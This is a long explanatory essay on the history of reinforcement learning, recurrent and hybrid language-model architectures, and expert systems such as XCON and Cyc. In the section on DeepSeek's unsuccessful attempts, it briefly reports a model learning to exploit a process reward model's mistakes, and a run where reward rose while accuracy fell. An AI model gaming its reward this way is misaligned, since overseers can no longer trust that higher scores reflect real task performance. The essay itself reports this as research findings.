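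The revival began with Harry Klopf, a scientist at a US Air Force laboratory. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a Communications of the ACM interview with Barto and Sutton, Sutton recalls Klopf's complaint that machine learning had lost the idea of an agent and "had become pattern recognition". Klopf believed that neurons seek pleasure and avoid pain, and he persuaded the Air Force to fund a project at the University of Massachusetts to examine the theory. Barto joined in 1977 as a postdoctoral researcher. Sutton, who had found Klopf's work in the Stanford library and written to him, came soon afterwards as a student. For about five years they had almost no duties except to write reports for the Air Force. They rejected parts of Klopf's theory but kept the distinction between learning from scores and learning from answers. Other researchers rarely cited the work at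 first, but Barto and Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for it.

This is the winners' own account. Pollack and Blair give a plainer reason for the neglect in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, where they say AI researchers gave up on programs that taught themselves because such programs ran into problems of scale. Samuel's checkers player, which never reached expert strength, fits that explanation, while Widrow's blackjack rule, which researchers didn't pursue, fits Barto and Sutton's better. The reason for the neglect affects how long the error lasts. Researchers who drop an idea because of a known obstacle have a reason to return to it when the obstacle goes. If they have merely lost sight of the idea, they won't think of it again when computers or data change, and someone like Klopf has to go looking for it.

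### TD-Gammon, and what people concluded from it

In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM combined temporal-difference learning with a small neural network. His program, TD-Gammon, took in a backgammon position through 198 inputs and estimated the chance of winning. It played both sides, choosing from about 20 available moves the one that led to the position with the best estimate. Backpropagation then adjusted the network's weights to bring successive estimates closer together. The first games could last thousands of moves. After about 300,000 games, TD-Gammon played as well as the best existing programs, including another of Tesauro's that had learned from experts' moves. A later version, with some expert knowledge added to its inputs and 1.5 million games of practice, lost to a leading human player by one point over 40 games. Top players changed some of their opening moves to match the program's.

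Researchers then tried similar methods on Go, chess and checkers, without comparable success. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996), Kaelbling, Littman and Moore judged that very few of the field's techniques scaled to larger problems. They advised researchers to build in human knowledge instead of making programs learn from scratch, for instance by having programs imitate someone or by breaking a task into parts.

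According to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), many people decided that backgammon was a special case. The dice force a program into positions it would never have chosen, and they also give similar positions similar chances of winning.

Pollack and Blair went further and argued that temporal differences had little to do with the success. They started with a network of the same general design with all its weights at zero, and repeatedly played it against a copy with random noise added to its weights. If the copy won enough games, they moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's. After 100,000 rounds, the network won about 40% of its games against Pubeval, a strong public program, and their best network won 45%. They considered these results comparable to Tesauro's from 1992 and attributed them to the nature of backgammon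 and to self-play.

In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) tested his 1992 networks against the same opponent. The one with as many hidden units as Pollack and Blair's network won nearly 56% of its games. He estimated the gap between the two networks at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale for human players, roughly the difference between an average player and a world-class one. Temporal-difference learning therefore did matter, but Tesauro's reply could not explain why the method had failed at Go.

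*TDLeaf(lambda)*, a 1999 paper, offered a better explanation. A backgammon program can play well by looking one move ahead, but positions in chess and Go are hard to judge without a deep search. The paper therefore combined temporal differences with search. KnightCap, a chess program that used the combination, climbed from a rating of 1650 to 2100 in 308 games on an internet server. It started with sensible values for the pieces and played against people, so it did not learn from scratch, but its improvement was fair evidence that the method suited games other than backgammon.

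Mathematicians had shown that estimates can grow without limit when a neural network learns by temporal-difference methods, so most researchers moved to linear methods, which add up weighted features that people have designed. They had good reasons to be cautious, but their choice left few people working on the combination that had produced TD-Gammon.

### Atari and Go

Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind returned to that combination in 2013. They used Q-learning, a relative of temporal-difference learning from 1989 that estimates the value of each possible action, with a convolutional network whose only input was the screen of an Atari video game. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, and a network that learns from them in order keeps overfitting to whatever has just happened. The team therefore stored the last million frames and trained the network on random samples of them. With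 the same settings for all seven games they tried, the program beat every earlier method on six and an expert human on three. By 2015 the group had extended the method to 49 games, at a level comparable to a professional games tester.

The store of past experience, known as experience replay, was about twenty years old; Long-Ji Lin had worked on it at Carnegie Mellon in the early 1990s. The large convolutional network and the graphics cards to run it came from image recognition, where both had just proved effective in AlexNet. Since reinforcement learning researchers had experience replay but lacked the other parts until then, it is doubtful that a bigger community in 2000 would have succeeded much sooner.

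In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo first learned to imitate moves from human games, then improved by playing itself, and it searched ahead during play. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) treats the Atari and Go results as clear evidence that stable training is possible after all.

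This contradicts the advice of Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, at least for board games, but the advice was sound at the time, because an attempt to train a Go program from scratch in 1996 would have failed. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million training games, only about three times as many as the later version of TD-Gammon, but it did far more computation for each move. TD-Gammon evaluated about 20 positions per move with a network of some 16,000 weights, whereas AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations with a network of millions of weights.

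### The doubts of 2016 to 2018

In a talk in December 2016, Yann LeCun made the general objection to reinforcement learning, which is that it gives a model little information to learn from. He compared intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning is the bulk, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. By his count, a reward carries a few bits for some of the examples, a human label carries between 10 and 10,000 bits, and predicting the missing parts of raw data, such as the next frames of a video, involves millions.

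Others found that the published results were fragile. Peter Henderson and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2017), trained a simulated running animal ten times with identical settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. They averaged five of the runs, then the other five, and got two learning curves that differed significantly on a standard test (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different methods. Papers at the time often reported five runs or fewer. The example shows that such a comparison can be badly misleading, but because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, it does not show how often this happens.

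Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google, published the best-known critique, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, in February 2018. When people asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought he was right at least 70% of the time. At the time, the best Atari method needed 18 million frames, about 83 hours of play, to match typical human scores on games that most people pick up in minutes. Three of his ten runs failed on the easy task of balancing a pendulum, a result that counted as working by the field's standards.

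Irpan also suggested remedies, including using reinforcement learning only as a finishing step on a model that had already learned most of what it needed by an easier method, as the first AlphaGo had. Reinforcement learning later came into wide use this way. The critics were right about the deep reinforcement learning of 2018, but researchers mostly kept working on it, so nobody had to rediscover anything.

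### Reward on top of a language model

The first step was to learn the reward from people. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. They trained a network to predict the answers and used its output as the reward for reinforcement learning. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to define with a formula. OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 its human raters preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained this way, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

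The second step was to check the model's answers directly instead of scoring them with a learned judge. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, learned through reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before answering. It solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a selective American mathematics competition, in a single try, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish its method, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published one that worked, along with a model called R1.

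*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) describes DeepSeek's rule as giving one reward for a correct final answer and another for the required format, but none for the reasoning. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the words of the right answer more likely and those of the others less likely. If all four are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

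DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The model's single-try score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The credit assignment is crude, since every word in a right answer gets the same credit, including any mistakes that didn't affect the result.

Both the enthusiasts and the sceptics can find support here. The 1996 survey recommended imitation and built-in human knowledge, and a base model has plenty of both. LeCun's proportions also hold up. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's extra training at about $294,000, against $5.6 million for the base model. Sutton told Communications of the ACM that language models learn from humans rather than from experience, have no goals of their own, and merely use the tools of reinforcement learning. By his account, the method has been revived without its original aim.

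### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

The R1 paper has a short section headed "Unsuccessful Attempts", which is rare. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the field's published record as "the small fraction of runs that worked".

The first failure was the process reward model, a second network that scores each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. In principle, this solves the credit assignment problem. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step. It was also hard to judge whether a step was right, because automatic labels were poor and human labels were too slow to collect. The main model also learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

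The second was tree search in the style of AlphaGo, which explores many partial answers and uses a value network to decide which to extend. A Go player has at most 361 possible moves, while a language model picks each word or word fragment from a list of more than 100,000. So DeepSeek limited how far each branch could extend, but the search then got stuck on mediocre answers. DeepSeek also failed to train a value network good enough to guide the search.

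DeepSeek added that none of this proved the two approaches could not produce good reasoning models. In the same month, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported strong results from its Kimi k1.5 model without either approach. But Microsoft researchers had just used both, in a system called rStar-Math, to bring a small model to 53% on the AIME.

Rewarding only the final answer became standard, but its weaknesses kept researchers interested in the alternatives. Verma reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that such training does not ensure that a model's written reasoning can be checked, or that its answer depends on that reasoning. In November 2025 DeepSeek itself released DeepSeekMath-V2, which learned to write proofs using grades from a second model that assessed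 the whole argument. It reached gold-medal level on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Ten months after the R1 paper, DeepSeek was thus rewarding reasoning, though not with the step-by-step scorer it had dropped. Verma's book has a chapter on process rewards for agents, and Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches both process rewards and search.

Tree search has lasted best where a computer can check each step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three Olympiad problems in 2024, searches for proofs in the formal language Lean, whose checker rejects any invalid step. This avoids the difficulty DeepSeek had with judging partial answers. DeepSeek's negative results therefore seem right for search through ordinary text and for step-by-step scoring in large training runs in early 2025, but they are poor evidence that tree search or step-by-step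 scoring is a dead end in general.

### Does the training add abilities or bring them out?

A group at Tsinghua University started this dispute in April 2025 by giving models many tries at each problem. The group measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. According to the summary in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), the group found that training on checkable answers often raises the score for one try, but that the base model does as well or better with many tries.

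For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its tries, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate for a single try rises from 5% to 45%. But with 100 tries at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first. The reward rule makes this plausible, because the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

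Further evidence that the abilities were already there comes from work cited in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). Starting a base model's answer with a short cue recovered much of the gain from training. For one model the cue was "Alright", which can't have taught it any mathematics. Verma, whose experiments used one or a few graphics cards, titles a chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand".

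One objection is that the measure can count lucky guesses as successes. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have about a 23% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 256 tries. The Tsinghua group read some of the base models' successful answers and found valid reasoning behind most of them, which weakens the objection without removing it.

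The more serious reply, made in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), is that training improves simple steps a model can already do, and that these then combine into chains of reasoning it could not produce before. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the problem about once in 1,000 tries. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it succeeds in about 60% of tries. Researchers at Nvidia reported in May 2025 that longer training on more varied tasks let a small model solve some puzzles that its base model failed no matter how many tries it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* also argues that training can go beyond the base model, provided something other than the reward first brings the hard problems within reach.

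*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes it as an open question whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or mostly makes existing ones reliable. Part of the disagreement is about whether a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries counts as having the ability. The evidence from ordinary, short training runs favours the view that they mostly make existing abilities reliable. The evidence is much weaker for long runs on the largest models, where companies publish little and small gains in the reliability of each step would matter most.

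## Case history: recurrent architectures before and after the transformer

Between about 2017 and 2020, most language researchers gave up recurrent networks for the transformer. They knew what they were giving up and why, unlike the researchers who had drifted away from trial-and-error learning. By 2026, recurrent layers had returned to several of the largest models that anyone can download. These layers are simpler than the old ones and work alongside the transformer's attention mechanism, so it is debatable how much of the old idea has returned.

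### Why recurrent networks forget

A recurrent network keeps a state, a fixed-size list of numbers that serves as its memory. At each step t, it combines a new item xₜ with the previous state hₜ₋₁ to produce a new state hₜ, using the same weights every time. Backpropagation treats each step as a layer, so a passage of 100 words becomes a network 100 layers deep.

On the way back, each step multiplies the error signal by a factor measuring how much a small change in the old state would change the new one. If that factor is always 0.9, only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027, of the signal remains after 100 steps. The network then gets almost no information about how a word 100 steps ago affected its error, so it can't learn to remember that word. If the factor is 1.1, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold over 100 steps and training becomes unstable. Zucchet and Orvieto explain in *Recurrent neural networks*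 (2024) that the factor in a real network is a matrix, but the signal still tends to vanish or explode.

Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in a student thesis in 1991. In 1997 he and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy, the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. In its standard form, it keeps a memory cell c that it updates mostly by addition:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜnₜ

Here nₜ is new content, and fₜ and iₜ are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and its previous state. The forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old memory to keep, and the input gate iₜ sets how much new content to add. If the network learns to hold fₜ at 0.999, about 90% of the error signal remains after 100 steps along the cell.

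The 1997 version of long short-term memory (LSTM) had no forget gate, so the cell's contents were multiplied by exactly 1 at each step. It could carry information across more than 1,000 steps of artificial sequences, but on a long continuous stream the cell's contents could grow without limit. Felix Gers, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added the forget gate about two years later.

### A slow start, then speech and translation

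*Were RNNs All We Needed?* (Feng, Tung et al., 2024) says that recurrent networks "dominated the field for two decades" before the transformer. This overstates their dominance, because for more than ten years after the LSTM was published in 1997, few people outside Schmidhuber's circle used it, and statistical methods still dominated speech recognition and translation.

The LSTM appeared at a bad time, during the second decline of neural networks. It was slow to train, and its best results were on artificial puzzles. Speech researchers already had hidden Markov models with years of engineering behind them. Training an LSTM to replace those models also required a label for every instant of a recording, but recordings normally come with only a transcript. In 2006 Alex Graves, Schmidhuber and others found a way to train on the transcript alone.

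LSTMs won handwriting recognition contests in 2009. In 2013 Graves, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and Geoffrey Hinton used them to set a record on a standard speech test. A year later Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google used one LSTM to encode an English sentence and another to generate the French translation from that encoding. Their system scored slightly higher than a conventional statistical one. When Google Translate began switching to LSTMs in 2016, Google reported about 60% fewer errors than with its old system.

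The field had not adopted the LSTM in those early years, so the LSTM was not really an abandoned idea. Schmidhuber's own collaborators developed both the forget gate and the method for learning from transcripts, so a larger community might well have found these improvements sooner. That community would still have had to wait for fast graphics cards and large collections of recorded speech and translated text.

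### Why the transformer won

Attention, the transformer's central mechanism, began as a fix for recurrent translation networks. These networks compressed each sentence into one fixed-size state, which lost detail when the sentence was long. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the network use its state at every word of the original sentence. In 2017 a group at Google kept the attention and removed the recurrence.

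A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, then averages their values, giving the best matches the most weight. The layer can therefore use a token 5,000 places back as easily as the previous one.

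*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) compares the costs for a sequence of T tokens. The table gives them per layer, ignoring constant factors.

| | Classic recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps that must run one after another | T | 1 |
| Longest path for an error signal between two tokens | T | 1 |
| Total training computation | T | T² |
| Memory needed to produce the next token | fixed | T |

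The short error path largely removes the vanishing gradient between distant tokens. Training in parallel mattered at least as much, because a graphics card does thousands of calculations at once, while an LSTM must process each sequence one step at a time. This is a clear case of Hooker's hardware lottery. The transformer does more arithmetic in total, but in 2017 researchers mostly worked with single sentences, for which T² is small.

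### Merity's dissent

In *Single Headed Attention RNN*, Merity (2019) argued that the field had settled too quickly. Friends had told Merity, an independent researcher, that the LSTM was "dead technology". Merity added attention to an LSTM language model and trained it on a single graphics card in about a day to predict the next character in a 100-million-character extract from Wikipedia. The model was scored on the average number of bits needed to encode each character, so lower is better.

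| Model | Weights | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Merity's LSTM, no attention | 51 million | 1.330 |
| Merity's LSTM, one attention head | 52 million | 1.076 |
| Merity's LSTM, four attention heads | 54 million | 1.068 |
| Transformer-XL, 12 layers | 41 million | 1.06 |
| Transformer-XL, 18 layers | 88 million | 1.03 |

A head is one copy of the attention mechanism, and the transformers in the table had 160 each. Adding a single head to the LSTM closed most of the gap between its score and theirs, but the first row exaggerates the effect because Merity reused the four-head model's settings without tuning them. Another group's well-tuned LSTM scored 1.146 with no attention, so the benefit of the single head may be nearer 0.07 than 0.25.

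Merity showed that an LSTM with a little attention added was still competitive on a small benchmark. This was weak evidence about large models, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale and Merity's network still had to process each sequence one step at a time during training.

### Removing one dependency

To calculate its gates at step 50, an LSTM needs its state from step 49. If the gates depend only on the current input, a computer can calculate all of them at once, before it knows any of the states. The update then has the form

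hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

with every aₜ and bₜ known in advance. Two such steps in a row are equivalent to a single step of the same form, because a₂(a₁h₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂). Here are four steps, done one at a time from a starting state of h₀ = 8.

| Step | a | b | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 × 8 + 2 = 6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × 6 + 1 = 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 × 4 + 0 = 4 |
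| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 × 4 + 3 = 5 |

With two processors, the first can merge steps 1 and 2 into a single step with a = 0.25 and b = 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, while the second merges steps 3 and 4 into one with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5 × 0 + 3 = 3. Merging these two results gives a = 0.125 and b = 0.5 × 2 + 3 = 4, so the final state is 0.125 × 8 + 4 = 5, as before. The states in between can be computed from the same values. For example, h₂ = 0.25 × 8 + 2 = 4.

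This method, called a parallel scan, takes two rounds of merging for four steps and 12 for 4,096, plus about as many more to fill in the intermediate states. Guy Blelloch described the general technique in 1990, and Eric Martin and Chris Cundy applied it to recurrent networks in 2018. The main technique behind the revival was therefore published within about a year of the transformer, but few people adopted it.

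### From state-space models to a minimal LSTM

The revival came instead from state-space models, whose updates are derived from equations engineers use for systems that change continuously over time. In 2021 Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré at Stanford introduced one called S4, in which the factor a is the same at every step, whatever the input. S4 was the first model to solve Path-X, a test in which a network reads an image as a sequence of 16,384 pixels and decides whether a line connects two dots. Earlier models had done no better than guessing.

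In 2023 Antonio Orvieto and colleagues showed that the engineering equations were not essential. They started from an ordinary recurrent network, made its update linear, and adjusted how its weights were set and scaled. The result, the Linear Recurrent Unit, performed about as well as S4.

Zucchet and Orvieto later explained why the adjustments matter. A network that retains information for longer has a factor closer to 1, which makes its state extremely sensitive to changes in that factor, even if no gradient explodes. Their formulas imply that, with unrelated inputs, raising the factor from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the average squared state about 10 times larger, but the average squared effect of a change in the factor about 950 times larger. Shrinking the inputs and making finer adjustments near 1 eases the problem, and LSTMs and state-space models both have features that do some of this. Researchers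 in the 1990s therefore faced a second obstacle besides the vanishing gradient, and few had noticed it.

S4's fixed factor suited language poorly because a language model has to keep some words and ignore others. Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba, published in late 2023, let the update depend on the current input, as the LSTM's gates do. On the selective copying task, which requires a model to reproduce certain tokens and skip the filler between them, S4 scored 18.3% and Mamba 99.8%.

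Feng, Bengio and colleagues then went back to the LSTM and to the GRU, a simpler relative from 2014. They removed the gates' dependence on the previous state, along with some other parts, and called the results minLSTM and minGRU. With three layers, minGRU scored 99.5% on selective copying and minLSTM 96.0%. With one layer, both scored under 40%, because the gates in a single layer don't depend on earlier tokens. When the team wrote the old and new networks in plain code, each training step on sequences of 4,096 tokens was more than 1,300 times faster with the new ones.

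Feng and colleagues also trained four models to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. The final losses were 1.547 for a transformer, 1.548 for minGRU, 1.555 for minLSTM and 1.575 for Mamba. Shakespeare's works are a tiny dataset for a language model, and the team used old graphics cards with 16 gigabytes of memory. The team thought the results would probably hold at larger scale, but such a small test could hardly have revealed a problem that appears only in large models.

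### What large models use in 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the designs of their strongest models, so the public evidence comes from models that anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* catalogues the layers of dozens of them. Several of the largest are hybrids, which mix recurrent layers with a smaller number of attention layers.

| Model (maker) | Released in 2026 | Total weights | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
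|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | early in the year | 397 billion | 45 | 15 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | June | 550 billion | 48 | 12 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July | 2.8 trillion | 69 | 24 |
| A multimodal GLM (Z.ai) | August | 320 billion | 34 | 11 |
| A large Ling model (Ant Group) | October | 560 billion | 63 | 9 |

Nvidia uses a later version of Mamba. The others use linear attention, in which the state is a matrix S that stores associations between keys and values. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu et al., 2026) gives the update for the version in Qwen3.5. Leaving out the gradual forgetting, the update adds β(v − Sk)kᵀ to S, where k is the new key, v is the new value and β sets the size of the correction. This is Widrow and Hoff's LMS rule, with v as the desired answer and Sk as the actual one. The update is also linear in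 S, so a computer can still process the steps in parallel.

Hybrids mainly save memory. An attention layer must store a key and a value for every earlier token, whereas a recurrent layer's state stays the same size. At Kimi K3's maximum context length of about a million tokens, its 24 attention layers need 27 gigabytes of memory by Raschka's figures. If all 93 layers used the same kind of attention, they would need about 105 gigabytes.

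Many makers save computation and memory in other ways. DeepSeek's V4 compresses the stored keys and values, Mistral's largest model has each token consult only the 2,048 most relevant earlier ones, and Meta's restricts most layers to nearby text. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 releases from 14 model families and found that designs were diversifying rather than converging. Z.ai may not have settled on a design either, since its GLM-5.4, announced in November, has none of the recurrent layers that its August model used.

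### MiniMax goes back to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax was early to build a very large hybrid model. Its MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025, had seven linear attention layers for every full attention layer. In October 2025 the company released MiniMax M2, which used full attention in every layer.

Haohai Sun, who led M2's initial training, gives the reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The earlier hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the time and in small experiments. At larger scale it had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning", which requires combining several facts. The team devised a test for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed, but could not tell whether the test would still be informative for bigger models or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses.

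Sun's other reasons were practical. Linear attention lost more accuracy when the team stored its state in low-precision numbers, and it did not yet work well with two standard ways of speeding up a deployed model. One of these, prefix caching, reuses computation when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one.

Some readers took this as proof that the alternatives to full attention were finished. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025), a blogger whose team was building hybrids, replied that MiniMax had not said this. That is correct, since Sun wrote that the company was still working on alternatives.

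*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report, compares full attention in detail with a different kind of hybrid, in which some layers save compute by attending only to nearby text. That hybrid matched full attention on general knowledge and on searches through 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, its score for finding the most common words in a text fell from 90 to 72. The report gives no scores for the failure of linear attention, so outsiders can't judge how serious it was.

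The largest evidence for hybrid designs is Kimi K3. Moonshot AI says on its Kimi website that K3 trails only the best closed models and turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. That figure covers all the changes between the two models, including better data, and Raschka warns that comparisons of this kind cannot isolate the effect of a hybrid design. Still, Moonshot wrote software for prefix caching with its recurrent layers nine months after Sun listed prefix caching as an obstacle.

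MiniMax didn't stay with full attention either. Its M3, released in June 2026, uses sparse attention in 57 of 60 layers, so each token in those layers attends to only some of the earlier ones. Its successor, released in October, uses sparse attention in all 60. IBM's case is less clear. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* lists Granite 4.0 among the hybrids, while the 30-billion-weight Granite 4.1 uses only full attention. However, the 4.0 family also included ordinary transformers, so IBM may have made this choice for one model only.

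### What the recurrent layers remember

A fixed-size state can hold only a limited amount of information. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, a random token carries 17 bits. A state of a million bits therefore can't store more than about 59,000 random tokens exactly. Samy Jelassi and colleagues found in 2024 that transformers were much better than state-space models of similar size at copying text and at looking up numbers in a phone book. Attention can access the whole text, so it only has to find the right place in it.

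Qiao and colleagues tested which layers of a hybrid retain information from far back in a text. They built hybrids with equal numbers of attention layers and recurrent layers, which need less computation, and restricted one kind at a time to roughly the last 2,048 tokens. Restricting the attention layers made predictions on long documents sharply worse. Restricting the recurrent layers made hardly any difference, although their design allows them to carry information further. In a second experiment, the team hid a piece of information in a long text and checked after each layer whether a simple classifier could recover it. The classifier's accuracy rose almost entirely at attention layers in the middle of the network.

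The models in these experiments had about 104 million weights, not counting the tables that represent the vocabulary. At that size, every kind of hybrid eventually handled long documents about as well as a full transformer. MiniMax's small hybrids also matched full attention, and only its larger ones fell short, so Qiao and colleagues' result does little to settle whether large hybrids perform worse than full transformers.

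### How much of the old idea returned

Two parts of the LSTM have returned, the fixed-size memory and the gates that control what it keeps. In the large hybrids, the gates no longer depend on the previous state, because that dependence made the LSTM slow to train. With a positive factor a, the larger of two possible states stays larger after an update, so no such unit can simply switch back and forth between two values. That is the obvious way to track whether a count is odd or even, and a classic recurrent network can do it easily. The loss may be small for ordinary language. Hochreiter's group revised the LSTM in 2024, and Feng and colleagues report that its fully parallel version did about as well as the versions that kept the old dependence.

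Some researchers are trying to bring back the rest. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* proposes training a transformer to produce good memory states, then training a classic recurrent network to reproduce them one step at a time. *The Recurrent Transformer* (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026) puts recurrence inside attention layers, so each token can use the finished output of earlier tokens. The paper's six-layer model, with 300 million weights, predicted text slightly better than a standard 24-layer transformer. Neither method has yet appeared in a very large model.

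The LSTM was designed to carry information over long distances, and attention now does that job, at least in small hybrids. Recurrence has therefore come back with a decisive modification and in a smaller role. The people who left it in 2017 were right about the LSTM as it stood, and they probably lost little by staying away for several years. Sun says that, in theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention once a sequence reaches a few thousand tokens. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, had a context window of only 2,048 tokens, so the main advantage of recurrence would have helped it very little.

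Merity's worry about researchers crowding into one direction is harder to dismiss, because much of what Sun found missing from linear attention was software and engineering. Full attention had both because nearly everyone had spent years working on it. Some of the transformer's present lead may come from that work, but nobody has run the comparison that would show how much.

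## Case histories of directions kept too long, and of quick and correct exits

Symbolic AI had the money and the institutions when researchers left neural networks in the 1960s. By the early 1980s it also had a commercial product, the expert system, which companies and governments in several countries were paying for. The big projects of that decade are the standard examples of researchers keeping a direction too long. Histories seldom mention cases in which researchers took up an idea, found something better and moved on within a few years. Any fair estimate of the field's reliability has to count those too.

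### Rules written by hand

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". The most successful was R1, later called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon built for the computer maker DEC. Customers ordered VAX computers as lists of parts, and DEC's technical editors checked each list by hand for missing or incompatible parts. DEC had tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job.

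XCON kept a list of facts about the current order. It repeatedly found the rules whose conditions matched those facts, picked one and carried out its action, which changed the facts. McDermott (1980) explained in *R1* that the rules were good enough to build one acceptable arrangement step by step, so the program did not try out several and compare them. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

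The problem was maintaining XCON, which started work in 1980 with about 750 rules. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that it had 6,200 and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. Rules affect each other only through the shared list of facts, so reading one rule doesn't show which others depend on it. Suppose 40 rules are written for a disk controller that fills one slot, and DEC brings out a controller that fills two. A programmer has to find all 40, and the program won't warn them about any they miss.

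Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they failed badly just outside their specialty. A program for diagnosing diseases might conclude that a rusty car with reddish spots had measles, because nobody had written a rule that cars don't fall ill. This brittleness was their main flaw, and it was public knowledge before most of the money was invested. John McCarthy, a founder of symbolic AI, wrote in 1983 that these programs lacked common sense and usually couldn't detect when a problem was beyond their limits.

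The market for the specialised computers that ran many expert systems collapsed in 1987, and most of the companies selling the software declined soon afterwards. Software Memories' *AI memories* says these vendors accomplished little overall, but lists successes in credit decisions at American Express and in airline scheduling and maintenance. Rules suited these jobs because the subject was narrow and the same decision came up thousands of times. They are still used in tax software and in hospital systems that warn about dangerous drug combinations. The dead end was the idea that adding more rules would turn narrow programs into general intelligence, and most customers stopped paying for that within about ten years.

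### Cyc

Douglas Lenat of Stanford thought expert systems were brittle because they had too little knowledge. His program Eurisko had won a national war-game tournament two years running with strange fleets it had designed, but it always stopped producing new ideas eventually. Lenat told Stanford Magazine (*Wise Up, Dumb Machine*, 2002) that he had concluded a computer needs a lot of knowledge before it can learn much, so people would have to enter common sense by hand until the program had enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

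Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium that American companies had set up because they feared Japanese competition. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) planned to encode the 30,000 articles of a one-volume encyclopedia, along with everything the articles assumed readers already knew. They estimated that this would take 150 person-years at a paragraph a day. One of their examples was "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Following this requires knowing that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news, which in turn requires knowing that news of famous people travels, especially to their enemies.

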